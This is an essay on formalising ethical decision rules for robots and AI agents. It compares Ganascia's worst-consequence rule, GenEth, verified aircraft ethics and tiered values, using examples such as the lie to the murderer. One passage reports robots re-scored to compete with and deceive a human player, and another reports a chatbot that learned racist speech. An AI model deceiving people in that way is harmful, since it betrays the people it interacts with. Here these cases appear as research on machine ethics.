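In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024), an agent has a value profile that sets a minimum score for each value instead of ranking the values. The agent also scores each statement about the world on every value relevant to it. A statement is acceptable if it reaches the minimum on all of those values. For example, someone with a low minimum for taste will drink any coffee, while someone with a high minimum will refuse most cups.

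A high score on one value cannot make up for a low score on another. In one of the paper's examples, the minimum is 2 for value P and 1 for value Q. A statement that scores 1 on P and 2 on Q fails, and would still fail if it scored 100 on Q. The agent may not perform any action that makes an unacceptable statement true, though in the basic version it may leave such a statement true if it already was. Wyner and colleagues call this a satisficing form of consequentialism, which requires consequences to be good enough but not necessarily the best.

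This works well for coffee but badly for the lie. Suppose the robot requires at least 2 for life and 1 for honesty. "The friend is murdered" scores 0 for life, and "the caller is deceived" scores 0 for honesty, so both answers are forbidden. The designers could permit the lie by lowering the minimum for honesty to 0, but then the robot could also lie to the postman.

Most people think deceiving the caller is acceptable *because* the alternative is a murder, and a test that considers one outcome at a time cannot express this. The designers could give "a murderer is deceived" a better honesty score than "a postman is deceived", but they would then have made the comparison themselves, and the score would not show it. Wyner and colleagues leave for future work the question of when an agent's values can justify an act, such as deceiving the murderer, that is not fully compatible with them.

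### Separating values from principles

Ganascia's model always tests an act by its worst consequence and lets only the values vary. In *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier let designers vary the test too. Their agents have three kinds of ethical information. Value supports specify which acts support or go against a value in a given situation. Moral rules classify acts or values as, for example, moral, quite good or immoral. Ethical principles then determine which acts are right, given what is moral, possible and desired. An agent ranks its principles and uses a lower one when the higher ones don't permit any available act.

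Cointe and colleagues tested this on a simulated stock market. Two ethical agents traded alongside eight that only speculated, while another ten per share placed random orders to keep the market active. The ethical agents believed that trading shares in EDF, the French energy company, helped fight climate change but went against promoting renewable energy because EDF produces nuclear power. They therefore classified it as both moral and immoral. They classified trading shares in Legrand, an electrical equipment maker with an environmental label, as only moral.

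The ethical agents' principles all excluded immoral acts, and the one they preferred required an act to be moral, possible and desired. Cointe and colleagues plotted the portfolio of one ethical agent. It traded Legrand most often and never traded EDF, so the number of EDF shares it held stayed the same throughout the simulation. Many ethical investors would want to sell such shares, but the agent objected to trading them at all, so it could not get rid of any it already had.

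Suppose the robot at the door has the values of honesty and life, and rules that make it immoral to act against either. The traders' principles would forbid both answers. Cointe and colleagues mention another principle, to take the most profitable action that breaks as few rules as possible. Each answer breaks one rule, so the robot would choose between the lie and the murder based on which was more profitable. To avoid this, the designers would need a principle that treats some breaches as worse than others, so they would again have to compare lying with murder.

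The separation is more useful for locating disagreements. Two investors may both value the environment but disagree about whether nuclear power helps it, or they may agree about that but disagree about whether a good effect can excuse a bad one. In Ganascia's value order, both disagreements could appear as the same missing or reversed comparison. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier later proposed, in *Ethical judgment in the decision process of a BDI agent*, that an agent could use the same kind of model to judge other agents' behaviour as well as its own.

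### Learning principles from experts

Designers can also ask experts about particular cases and let a program work out a general principle from their answers. Michael Anderson, Susan Anderson and Chris Armen did this with MedEthEx, a system for dilemmas involving three prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty outweighs them. The duties could combine in 18 ways, and the system needed only four training cases to find a principle that covered the rest.

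Anderson and Anderson, in *GenEth*, offered a more general tool. Ethicists choose the features that matter in a domain, such as driving, and the corresponding duties. They score each possible act on how far it satisfies or violates each duty, and they judge which of two acts is better. The program then searches for a condition on the differences between the acts' scores that fits all the verdicts. If experts told it to lie to murderers but not to postmen, it might infer that a lie is right when it prevents at least a certain amount of additional harm. The experts would not have to write down that murder is worse than lying, but the program would still depend on their judgment that it is.

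GenEth agreed with a panel of five ethicists 88% of the time. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan finds this result unimpressive, partly because the test cases were easy, such as what a car should do about a bale of hay in its lane. Arvan also objects to judging a machine by how often it agrees with us, since one that agrees 99% of the time may still do something monstrous the other 1%.

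Arvan's main objection concerns the meaning of moral terms such as "harm", "innocent" and "lie". If designers fix the meaning strictly, the machine will apply it in cases where hardly anyone would. For example, a robot forbidden to lie could not read a child a bedtime story if a lie is defined as any statement it believes to be false. If the machine can interpret the terms for itself, it may find excuses, perhaps by deliberately misleading people with true statements and claiming that this is not lying. If it learns the terms from human behaviour, nobody can predict what it will learn, and it may copy our worst conduct. Arvan's example is a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist and genocidal speech in less than a day.

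Arvan imagines a case to show that GenEth is too strict. Two families who are old friends are driving side by side, and a distracted driver is about to hit the first family's car from behind, causing a pile-up that could kill six people. The first family's car could prevent this by swerving into the other family's car, but that would kill the other family's three children. Arvan thinks that GenEth would almost certainly swerve, and that many of us would be horrified, because GenEth ignores the families' friendship and the distracted driver's negligence.

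This is a thought experiment, not a test of the program, and it seems to show something different from what Arvan intends. We can agree completely about what "harm" means and still think that friendship or negligence should count as well. GenEth's problem here is that nobody gave it those features. The ethicists could add them, although Arvan doubts they would agree on how much weight each should get. The objection about meaning is stronger for a rule such as "do not lie", where most of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a lie.

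Arvan still thinks machines could be ethical. Arvan proposes that they should imagine possible futures from other people's points of view and try to stay within the range of interpretations the moral community has negotiated. Designers would then have to decide who belongs to that community.

### Good values and bad ones

All these methods work equally well with terrible values. If the designers replace "murder ≻ lie" with "lie ≻ murder", Ganascia's agent tells the murderer where the friend is. A company could also rank lost revenue as worse than murder, and the agent would apply that ranking in the same way.

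Winfield's robot near the hole could go wrong in a similar way. If its builders had made it prefer the moves most dangerous for the human, it could have used the same simulation to decide to stand still and let her fall.

Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrated the problem with real robots in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. The task resembled a shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball, and the robot knew the right answer. With its original scoring, the robot helped the player. One small change to the scoring made it compete with the player, and another made it behave aggressively and mislead the player into losing. Both altered versions needed the same ability to predict consequences that had made the first robot helpful. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that engineers alone cannot prevent such misuse and that legislation is needed.

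This is a serious problem for Ganascia if his model is meant to explain what makes a ranking a *moral* one, because the model doesn't explain that. It is less serious if the model is meant to explain how moral agents choose. Bad people also face conflicting intentions and choose among them, so such a model should allow for bad choices.

In 2007, Ganascia suggested that logic might provide part of an answer, by making it possible to state conditions that any acceptable ethical system must meet. For example, the system must always permit at least one decision, and people who live by it must be able to trust almost anyone. Such conditions would rule out systems such as one that gives everyone a right to lie, but not obviously the robot that ranks lying as worse than murder, since people can fully trust what it says.

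Ganascia can also reply that a neutral form makes values easier to examine, which was one of his reasons for programming ethical systems. Someone who sees "lie ≻ murder" on a list can object to it before a robot acts on it.

In Bench-Capon's example from team chess, a program can force a draw, or play on and probably lose, but its team needs a win. If it takes the draw and its preferences are explicit, we can see that it put its own record ahead of the team. In a program that combines many factors into one score, that preference might be hard to find.

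This reply is convincing for short lists, but less so for 4,950 comparisons, which few people would read, or for a learned principle whose important choices are in the numbers that the experts assigned. It also assumes that the owner lets others inspect the scoring. A criminal who wants an aggressive robot will not publish it, which is why Vanderelst and Winfield turned to the law.

### Whose values count

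Even if everyone can read the list, people may disagree about what should be on it. Anderson and Anderson would rely on a consensus of ethicists. In the 2018 version of *GenEth*, they argued that such a consensus is likely in many areas where we will use these machines, because we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another.

That is plausible for a car and a bale of hay, but a machine often has to treat one person in a way that affects another. The robot at the door has to decide whether the caller's claim to an honest answer matters more than the friend's life, and Kant and Constant disagreed about this. Arvan adds that ethicists disagree about which principles are true, what they mean and how to apply them to cases such as abortion and torture.

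Wyner and colleagues would let each agent have its own value profile. Two agents could cooperate on a plan if every result was acceptable under both profiles, even if for different reasons. Separate profiles are reasonable when the owner bears the consequences, as with coffee or, to some extent, investments. They are a poor way to decide how a robot should answer the murderer, because the friend's life may depend on the values of whoever bought the robot.

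We could instead put each comparison to a vote, but majorities can produce a list that no agent can use. Suppose three people rank betraying a secret, breaking a promise and telling a lie, from worst to least bad:

| Person | Worst | Middle | Least bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Secret | Promise | Lie |
| Ben | Promise | Lie | Secret |
| Clara | Lie | Secret | Promise |

Anna and Clara think betraying the secret is worse than breaking the promise. Anna and Ben think breaking the promise is worse than lying, and Ben and Clara think lying is worse than betraying the secret. Each judgment has a majority, but together they form a cycle, so an agent that must do one of the three things has no least bad choice.

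A more cautious method would be to keep only the comparisons that everyone accepts. These cannot form a circle as long as no individual's ranking does. In most groups, everyone would probably accept that murder is worse than lying. Many other pairs would remain unranked, and the robot would have to refer those choices to a person, who may not be available when the murderer arrives. Someone would also have to decide whose rankings to count, because a single dissenter could remove any comparison.

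## Choosing the option whose worst consequence is least bad

Ganascia's agent sorts its intentions into consistent options, adds the consequences of each, and then uses the value order to choose between them. For the murderer's question, the options are {lie} and {¬lie, murder}. Ganascia's 2012 paper for Konieczny and Meyer summarizes this as choosing the action whose worst consequences are least bad. Three definitions are meant to turn this into a procedure, but they do not quite match the summary.

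### The three definitions

Definition 2 compares two acts or outcomes, a and b. Write a ⊨c x for "x is a consequence of a", and x ∥ y for "x and y are not comparable", which means that neither is worse than the other. Then a ≻c b, or "a is worse than b once we count consequences", if and only if there is an x with a ⊨c x such that:

- x ≻ y for some y with b ⊨c y, and
- x ≻ y or x ∥ y for every y with b ⊨c y.

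In words, a has a consequence that is worse than at least one consequence of b, and no consequence of b is worse than it. The paper prints ≻c on both sides of this definition, which makes it circular. Ganascia presumably meant x and y to be compared by the value order, so the calculations below use that order.

Definition 3 extends the comparison to whole options. A ≻c B if and only if there is an a in A such that:

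- a ≻c b for some b in B, and
- a ≻c b or a ∥ b for every b in B.

A is worse than B if some member of A is worse than at least one member of B, and no member of B is worse than that member of A. The symbol ∥ means that neither is worse than the other in the sense of Definition 2.

Under Definition 6, the agent may choose any optimal option. If Ω is the set of consistent options, A is optimal if and only if there is no B in Ω with A ≻c B. In other words, a consistent option is optimal unless it is worse than another consistent option. Several options can be optimal at once, and the paper gives no way of choosing among them.

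Under these definitions, an outcome can make one option worse than another without being worse than every outcome of the other option. One option can therefore count as worse even if the designers never compared some of the outcomes, which causes a problem in Ganascia's own example.

### The lie under three value orders

Ganascia ran the murderer's question with three lists of values. The first contains only "lie ≻ ¬lie", so lying is bad and the agent has no value about murder. The second adds "murder ≻ ¬murder", so murder is bad too. The third adds "murder ≻ lie", so murder is worse than lying. The table compares his verdicts with those that follow from his definitions.

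| Values | Verdict in the paper | Verdict by the definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Lying is bad | Tell the truth | Tell the truth |
| Murder is also bad | Tie | Tell the truth |
| Murder is worse than lying | Lie | Lie |

If the agent objects only to lying, it tells the truth and the friend dies. We should expect this from an agent that has no objection to murder, though Ganascia called a similar result "a little bit paradoxical". Similarly, if the guest at the crab dinner objects only to eating with his fingers, he refuses the crab and hurts his host.

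When murder is worse than lying, {¬lie, murder} contains a consequence worse than anything in {lie}, so the agent lies, as Ganascia intended.

The mismatch arises when lying and murder are both bad but the designers have not compared them. Ganascia says that the agent cannot discriminate between the options, and his 2007 program also split evenly at this point. But lying is worse than telling the truth and not comparable with murder. Lying is therefore worse than one member of {¬lie, murder}, and neither member is worse than lying, so {lie} is the worse option. Murder is worse than no murder, but {lie} does not contain "no murder", so {¬lie, murder} does not count as worse than {lie}. The agent tells the truth, and the value against murder has no effect.

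We might try to fix this by adding "no murder" to the lying option, which makes it {lie, ¬murder}. Murder is worse than no murder, so {¬lie, murder} is now worse than {lie, ¬murder}. But lying is still worse than telling the truth, so {lie, ¬murder} is also worse than {¬lie, murder}. Each option is worse than the other, so neither is optimal and the agent has no permissible option.

The result changes again if the designers write a consequential rule that lying leads to no murder. Murder is worse than something the lie leads to, so it counts as worse than the lie under Definition 2, and the agent lies. An agent with the same two values may therefore tell the truth, lie or find no acceptable option, depending on how its designers represent the absence of a murder.

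### Outcomes that the options share

A different problem appears when two options have the same worst outcome. If murder is worse than lying, {murder} and {murder, lie} are two such options. Most of us would say that the added lie makes things slightly worse, or at least no better.

Whether {murder} is worse than {murder, lie} depends on whether an outcome is comparable with itself. Ganascia calls two outcomes incomparable if neither is worse than the other. Murder is not worse than murder, so by this definition it is incomparable with itself. The murder in {murder} is then worse than the lie in {murder, lie} and incomparable with the murder there. By Definition 3, this makes {murder} the worse option, so adding a lie to a murder makes the option better. If instead an outcome is always comparable with itself, neither option is worse than the other, so adding the lie makes no difference.

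This could easily matter in practice. Suppose the murderer already knows where your friend is and will kill him whatever the robot says. The options are {lie, murder} and {¬lie, murder}. If murder is incomparable with itself, each option is worse than the other, and neither is optimal. If it is comparable with itself, both are optimal, and the robot is allowed to tell a lie that helps nobody. Under either reading, the robot doesn't have to tell the truth, even though its designers told it that lying is bad.

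A fairly small repair deals with all these cases:

1. Keep only the bad outcomes in each option. An outcome is bad if the value order ranks it as worse than its own negation, or as worse than something else that is bad.
2. Strike out the outcomes that both options contain.
3. Count an option as worse if something left in it is worse than everything left in the other. If the other has nothing left, any remaining bad outcome is enough.

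In the case of the pointless lie, the repaired rule removes the murder from both options. This leaves a lie in one option and nothing bad in the other, so the robot tells the truth. For the same reason, {murder, lie} is now worse than {murder}. The repaired rule also matches Ganascia's verdict on each of his three lists. In particular, when lying and murder are both bad but nobody has compared them, neither option is worse, and the agent faces the tie he described. Two options can no longer each be worse than the other, and the comparisons cannot form a cycle as long as the value order has none, so at least one option is always optimal.

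### A verified rule for aircraft

In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, the computer scientist Louise Dennis describes a similar rule for comparing plans. Designers rank ethical concerns, for example by treating killing as worse than stealing and stealing as worse than lying. A plan that violates a concern is worse than one that violates none. If both plans violate some concern, the agent sets aside the violations they share and compares each plan's most serious remaining violation. If these are equally serious, the plan with more violations is worse.

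Dennis, Fisher and colleagues developed an early version for unmanned aircraft in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. The aircraft is a belief-desire-intention agent like Ganascia's. Its ordinary plans follow the rules of the air, and the designers assume that those plans are ethical. The agent reasons about ethics only when no ordinary plan is available or the current one is failing. A separate planner then supplies alternatives, each labelled with the concerns it might violate, and the agent picks the least bad one.

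In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. It can turn left and risk damaging itself and the runway lights, turn right and risk damaging itself and hitting a member of the airport staff, or go straight on and risk hitting a manned aircraft that is crossing the runway. The designers ranked the possible outcomes from least to most serious: damage to the aircraft, damage to airport hardware, hitting people on the ground, and hitting a manned aircraft. The aircraft turns left because the worst outcome it risks there is damage to the runway lights, which is less serious than hitting a person or a manned aircraft.

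Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, verified that such an agent chooses the plan it believes is the most ethical available. They used model checking, in which a program searches every possible run of a system for one that breaks a stated condition. In one check they left the plans unnamed and tried every combination of violated concerns. In another, about an emergency landing, they fixed the plans and varied which were available. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe the landing sites: an empty field, a field with people in it, a field with overhead power lines, and an empty public road. The check confirmed that the aircraft would land on the road only if it had no empty field to land in.

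Ganascia's paper reports no such checks, and one would probably have exposed the missing tie. But a successful check shows only that the agent follows its ranking. Dennis and Fisher make this point about a related robot that ranked its options by Asimov's laws. They verified that it broke the law about protecting itself only when every other plan broke a more important law, but this did not show that the laws matched anyone's values.

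The brake-failure example shows how much the agent's choice depends on the ranking. Dennis and colleagues' program listing for it numbers the concerns in the opposite order from the text, presumably by mistake. Under the paper's convention, those numbers would make hitting the manned aircraft the least serious violation, so the agent would go straight on. It would still pass the test of always following its ranking. The landing scenarios are a more useful test, because somebody has to say in advance what the aircraft should do in a particular case.

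The aircraft avoids the problem Ganascia has with uncompared outcomes because its designers must rank every concern above, below or level with every other. This is manageable when there are only four concerns.

### Numbers and risks

Both the aircraft and Ganascia's agent decide by the most serious thing at stake, so both can ignore much else. Suppose we can put numbers on harms, with a broken promise counting as 3, an injury as 10 and a death as 100.

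Suppose a robot can either break eight promises or let one person suffer an injury. The worst consequence of the first option is a broken promise, a harm of 3, and the worst consequence of the second is the injury, a harm of 10. A robot following the worst-consequence rule would therefore break the promises, and it would do the same if there were 800 of them. But eight broken promises add up to a harm of 24, more than twice that of the injury, so a robot that adds up harms would keep the promises and allow the injury. My repair, which strikes out everything the options share, would not help, since the injury would still be the worst outcome left.

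Suppose the robot must choose between a certain injury and a 1-in-1,000 risk of a death. Under the worst-consequence rule, it chooses the injury, because a death is worse however unlikely it is. Someone who goes by expected value multiplies the harm of each outcome by its probability. This gives 0.1 for the risk of death and 10 for the injury, so she takes the risk. On these numbers, she would accept any risk of death below 10% to avoid the injury.

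The difference between the two rules is clearer when robots make the same choice repeatedly. If 1,000 robots each face it once, the worst-consequence rule leads to 1,000 injuries, while maximizing expected value leads to about one death on average and no injuries. Few people would design an ambulance service to follow the worst-consequence rule.

Because Ganascia's agent cannot represent probabilities, its designers have to decide whether an act "leads to" a death. If they say yes, the agent treats a remote chance as a certainty, and if they say no, it ignores the chance. They could add a separate outcome, "a 1-in-1,000 risk of death", and rank it below an injury, but they would need more entries for risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 20. The aircraft's planner has a similar limitation. It labels plans with the concerns they *risk* violating, and Dennis and colleagues state that they consider only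 whether a plan violates a concern, not to what degree. Dennis lists combining ethical reasoning with risk and uncertainty as future work.

Ganascia wrote that designers could turn his model into a utilitarian one by giving intentions numerical values based on pleasure and pain, adding up the values and choosing the highest total. The program he later wrote with Berreby and colleagues partly does this, because it gives an event that affects five people five times the weight of an event that affects one.

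Adding up harms also has problems. With the numbers above, 34 broken promises add up to a harm of 102, which makes them worse than a death. Many people think that no number of broken promises could be worse than a death, and judging each option by its worst consequence is consistent with this belief. One could object that we don't really think preventing deaths always comes first, since we accept small risks of death for modest benefits, as when we drive to a party. But accepting such a risk is different from letting an identifiable person die so that 34 people get what they were promised.

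The result of adding up harms also depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows precisely. Suppose a broken promise counts as 1 unit of harm and an injury as 50. Breaking the eight promises now does only 8 units of harm, so the robot that adds up harms should break them after all. The worst-consequence rule gives the same verdict with either set of numbers, because it uses only the fact that an injury is worse than a broken promise. This is an advantage if the designers are confident only of their ranking, but less of one if they also know that an injury is roughly three times as bad as a broken promise, since the rule doesn't use that information.

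### Harsanyi's objection and Rawls's defence

Economists and philosophers argued about this kind of rule long before anyone proposed it for robots. Under the maximin rule, you choose the option whose worst possible outcome is best. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls used it to argue for how a just society should be set up. He imagined people choosing their society's principles without knowing who they would be in it, and argued that they would be especially concerned with the position of the worst off.

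The economist John Harsanyi replied in "Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?" (1975). He imagined that you live in New York and have two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one in New York and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job you have to fly there, with a very small chance that the plane will crash. The worst outcome of the Chicago offer is death, so under maximin you should take the tedious job, however small the chance of a crash. He added that anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street. He thought people choosing principles for society should instead assume they have an equal chance of being anyone and maximise expected utility, which would lead them to favour the highest average level of well-being.

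Rawls thought maximin made sense for choices under uncertainty that meet three conditions, at least to a high degree: you have good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities, you care little about what you could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options have outcomes you could hardly accept. He argued that the choice of principles for a whole society meets these conditions, because the people choosing know nothing about their chances, and a bad choice could leave some of them in slavery. The flight to Chicago doesn't meet the first two, because we have good statistics on plane crashes and you care a lot about having a better job.

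This is a good defence of Rawls, but it does little to support Ganascia. The murder is certainly an outcome we could hardly accept, but the robot often has some idea how likely its predictions are. If someone knocks at the door and asks where your friend is, he is almost certainly not a murderer. Suppose we assign a lie a badness of 3, like a broken promise. To maximise expected value, the robot should then lie when telling the truth carries more than a 3% chance of a death, so it should lie to an armed man shouting threats but not to the postman. Under the worst-consequence rule, it should lie to both, unless the designers leave the possibility of a murderous postman out of its beliefs.

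In a 1974 article, "Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion", Rawls also said that he did not mean maximin to apply to small-scale situations, such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi found this restriction strange, because he did not see why the basic principles of morality should depend on how many people are involved. Whoever is right, a robot answering a door is in a small-scale situation, so Ganascia would need to defend the rule in some other way. He might say that his agent has no probabilities to work with, which is true, but that is a reason to give it some if they are available.

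Rawls's rule also differs from Ganascia's in what it compares. In *Dialogues on moral theories*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2018) formalise it for agents who propose moral codes for their society, where each code has some utility for each agent. A code is maximin optimal if no other available code gives a higher utility to whoever is worst off. They contrast this with choosing the code with the greatest total welfare, which they connect with rule utilitarianism, the view that we should follow the rules that do the most good.

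Rawls's rule ranks options by how the worst-off *person* fares, whereas Ganascia's ranks them by their worst *consequence*. In the example of the eight broken promises, if the robot made all eight to Anna, breaking them does her a total harm of 24, while keeping them leads to an injury that does Ben a harm of 10. If we compare people, the robot should keep its promises, because breaking them would leave Anna worse off than the injury would leave Ben. If it made the promises to eight different people, each would suffer a harm of only 3, so it should break them. Ganascia's rule gives the same answer in both cases because it doesn't take into account who suffers each harm. A rule meant to protect the worst off would have to.

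### Could priorities do the same work?

Ganascia claimed that his method does something logics with priorities cannot easily do. In such logics, designers decide in advance which rule or statement takes precedence in a conflict. He considered two ways of applying these logics to the murderer's question.

One approach is to give rules priorities. Ganascia objected that no rule allows the agent to lie, so there is nothing to give a high priority to. This is true of his informal statement of the example, which includes "you should not lie" and no rule in favour of lying. But in his formal version, one behaviour rule produces the intention to lie and another produces the intention to tell the truth, so a designer can rank the first above the second.

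The moral codes of Governatori and colleagues show how this would work. Each code consists of rules and a superiority relation that determines which rules take precedence. An argument for one conclusion defeats an argument for the opposite conclusion unless the rule behind that opposing argument is superior. If the rule for lying is superior, the argument for lying defeats the argument for telling the truth and is not defeated by it, so the robot lies.

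With only these two rules, the robot would also lie to the postman. The designer could replace the rule for lying with one that applies only when a murderer asks. This gives the right answer for both callers, but only by building the answer into the rule. If your friend has moved abroad and the truth can no longer hurt him, the robot will still lie to the murderer. If the consequential rules in Ganascia's model could use the facts of the situation, the agent would no longer predict a murder and would tell the truth. Ranking rules can therefore reproduce Ganascia's verdict on the original question, but it does not capture the reason for that verdict.

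The other way is to give priorities to statements and prefer the option containing the statement with the highest priority. The designers can give the highest priority to avoiding the worst outcome. Ganascia pointed out that the method fails if a high priority means that something is good. The option {¬lie, murder} contains both the best statement, that the agent tells the truth, and the worst, that someone is murdered, so the agent would choose it for the truth and ignore the murder.

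Grandi and colleagues do roughly this in their later model, which sorts values into tiers and has the robot consult a lower tier only to break a tie. If "nobody is murdered" is in the top tier and "I do not lie" is in the next, the robot lies, because lying satisfies the top tier and telling the truth does not. If both values are in the same tier, each plan satisfies one of them, which gives the tie that Ganascia wanted. If "I do not lie" is the only value, the robot tells the truth. The tiers reproduce all three of his verdicts, including one that his own definitions fail to produce. Because the robot works out what each plan would do, it has no reason to go on lying once your friend is safe.

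This model shows that priorities themselves are not the problem. Ganascia may still have been right about the logics he had in mind, since the model appeared ten years after his paper.

Grandi and colleagues offer two ways of comparing plans within a tier. Under the first, a plan is better only if it satisfies every value that the other plan satisfies and at least one more. Under the second, the robot counts the values that each plan satisfies. Suppose a robot can rescue either one person or five others, and "this person survives" is a separate value for each of the six. Under the first method, neither plan is better, because neither group includes the other. Under the second, the robot rescues the five. Counting therefore captures some of what the worst-consequence rule ignores, but only within a tier. If avoiding injuries is in a higher tier than keeping promises, the robot will still break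 any number of promises to prevent one injury.

The main example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which takes time, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying and, near an operating theatre, dangerous. It ranks doing nothing dangerous first, not annoying anyone second, and its goals of arriving and arriving without delay normally last, so it asks politely. For an urgent delivery, the designers can rank its goals above not annoying people, and then it sounds the horn. Near the operating theatre it asks politely even then, because avoiding danger still ranks first.

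The robot can also easily explain a choice between two plans, because one value or tier always decides the matter. It could say that it did not use the horn because that would have been dangerous. An agent that adds up many small drawbacks and risks usually has no such short explanation. A computer can also compare two given plans quickly, although finding out whether a better plan exists is as hard as some of the hardest problems in ordinary planning.

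The model assumes that each action has a definite result, so it cannot represent a 1-in-1,000 risk of death. Grandi and colleagues also acknowledge that it is less suited to values that a plan can satisfy to varying degrees.

Tiers also force designers to make comparisons that Ganascia's value order lets them leave open. Suppose the designers think that murder is worse than lying but cannot compare betraying a secret with either. Ganascia's list can contain "murder ≻ lie" and nothing about secrets. With tiers, the designers must put murder above lying and also assign a tier to betraying a secret. If they put it level with murder or higher, it becomes worse than lying, and if they put it below murder, murder becomes worse than betraying a secret.

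## Whether outcomes are all that matters

Ganascia concluded his 2012 paper by claiming that his consequentialist model is very general, because designers can decide which consequences count. An agent that considers only the consequences for itself follows what he called hedonism, more usually called egoism, while one that considers the consequences for others is altruistic. Designers could also choose whether to count intended or actual consequences. Utilitarianism needs numerical values, and he thought deontological theories would need more, namely a model of several agents and of what each of them knows.

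Egoism and altruism are easy to model. Suppose the murderer will smash the robot if it lies to him. If the designers rank "robot smashed" as the worst outcome and assign no value to the murder, the robot is an egoist and betrays the friend. If they rank the murder as worst, the robot is an altruist and lies even though it will be smashed.

The choice between intended and actual consequences is harder to find in the model. An agent cannot base its decision on actual consequences, because they have not happened yet. Under Ganascia's definition of intention, the agent intends everything it predicts, so counting only intended consequences would not change its choices.

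### A duty written as an outcome

A strict duty also does not seem to need a different model. Because the agent counts an act as one of that act's consequences, the value "lie ≻ ¬lie" makes a lie a bad outcome whatever else it leads to. If the designers also rank lying as worse than everything else, including murder, the agent will tell the truth whenever it can, however many people die. Like Kant, it will refuse to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is.

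A theory can count the act as part of the outcome and still be consequentialist. For example, a consequentialist can hold that the world is worse for containing a lie. But if lies are bad wherever they occur, she should tell one lie to stop other people from telling two equally bad ones, which Kant would refuse to do. In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) takes consequentialism to rank possibilities from a neutral perspective. From that perspective, it makes no difference who tells each lie.

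To "consequentialize" a moral theory that seems non-consequentialist is to show that it is a form of consequentialism. James Dreier proposed a simple way to do this in 1993, which is to build whatever features of an act count as relevant under the theory into the act's consequences. Douglas Portmore later developed the approach in detail. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* explains that an absolute ban on lying can be represented by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. Each agent then never lies, because she maximises the good as her own ranking defines it.

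Giving lies infinite disvalue causes trouble in a theory that uses probabilities. A one-in-a-million chance of telling a lie would have infinite expected disvalue, just like a certain lie, so people could hardly say anything. Ganascia's agent uses no probabilities and never adds up harms, so its designers only have to rank lying as the worst thing on the list to ban it.

People consequentialize for different reasons, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many objections apply only to some versions of the project. Portmore wanted to combine ordinary moral verdicts with the attractive idea that it cannot be wrong to bring about the outcome you have most reason to want. Dreier concluded that the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals matters less than the distinction between theories that give everyone the same aims and theories that give each person their own.

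If every moral theory were a form of consequentialism, calling a theory consequentialist would be uninformative. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some theories cannot be put in consequentialist form. Brown breaks the commitment to maximising the good into three conditions. Agent neutrality excludes theories that give different people different rankings of outcomes. "No moral dilemmas" requires every situation to offer at least one permissible act. Dominance requires, roughly, that a theory's verdicts in different situations fit together as if they came from one ranking. Brown describes theories that violate each condition.

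Ganascia's framework does not guarantee agent neutrality or rule out dilemmas. Each robot has its own value order, and designers may rank a robot's own lies as worse than anyone else's. Under the definitions as printed, two options can each be worse than the other, which leaves the robot with no permissible act. So designers can use the framework to build agents that are not consequentialists by Brown's definition.

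The definition of a consequentialist in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics* (Della Foresta, 2020) raises a different problem. A consequentialist must be able to rank outcomes without appealing to any idea of right action, and must explain what makes an act right entirely by the value of its consequences. If the designers wrote "lie ≻ ¬lie" because they think people ought not to lie, they used an idea of right action to produce the ranking, so the agent is not consequentialist in this sense. If they wrote the same ranking because they think lies make the world worse, the agent may be consequentialist.

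So the framework is more general than Ganascia claimed, since it can reproduce the verdicts of a strict duty without a second agent. But this generality makes the label "consequentialist" less informative. It means that the agent ranks its options by what they contain and lead to, but it doesn't settle whether the agent would ever lie to save a life. The framework does leave out Kant's reason for the ban on lying, which concerns what would happen if everyone adopted the liar's maxim. That reason involves other agents, and it may be what Ganascia had in mind when he set deontology aside.

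### Killing one to save others

Suppose a runaway train will kill five workmen unless the robot kills someone else. Both options lead to a death, so we can't tell which one the worst-consequence rule selects until we know how the designers describe the deaths and which outcomes they have compared. The table uses the repaired version of the rule, which ignores consequences that both options share. Killing and death are both bad in every row.

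| How the designers describe and rank the outcomes | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| One symbol, "someone dies", covers any number of deaths | Refuses to kill |
| "Five die" is worse than "one dies" and worse than "I kill" | Kills the one |
| "I kill" is worse than "five die" | Refuses to kill |
| "Five die" is worse than "one dies", but nobody has compared it with "I kill" | Either |

In the first row, the robot would also refuse if five million people were on the track, because "someone dies" appears on both sides and cancels out. In the other rows, the designers have settled the dispute between utilitarians and their opponents, or left it open, before the robot starts to reason.

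Many people think that you must not kill one person even to prevent others from killing two. Philosophers call such a duty agent-relative because it gives each person a different aim. Anna's aim, for example, is that Anna does not kill, whereas Ben's is that Ben does not. Suppose a gang will murder two hostages unless the robot murders one. If the robot has only the symbol "someone is murdered", it ranks both options equally, since someone is murdered either way, and it may murder the hostage. To give the robot the duty, its designers must distinguish "I murder" from "others murder" and rank "I murder" as worse.

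On Brown's account, a theory with such duties is not agent-neutral and so is not consequentialist. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, disagrees and defends "de se consequentialism", on which agent-neutral value is consistent with duties of this kind. A *de se* thought is one you have about yourself as yourself. Roughly, everyone could share a ranking on which "I murder someone" is worse than "others murder two people", although following it would lead different people to prevent different murders. If a company copied such a ranking, in the form of Ganascia's value order, onto a million robots, each robot would avoid committing murder itself. Two of these robots could still work against each other, and it is debatable whether that is neutral in any sense that matters.

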